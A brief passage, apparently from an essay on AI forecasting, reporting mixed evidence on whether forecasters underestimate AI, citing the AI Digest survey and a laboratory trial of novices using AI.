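
The forecasts least connected to benchmark scores are the most useful test of whether forecasters generally underestimate AI, and the results are mixed. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue but overestimated public concern, and forecasters of the laboratory trial overestimated the success rate of novices using AI by a factor of five.
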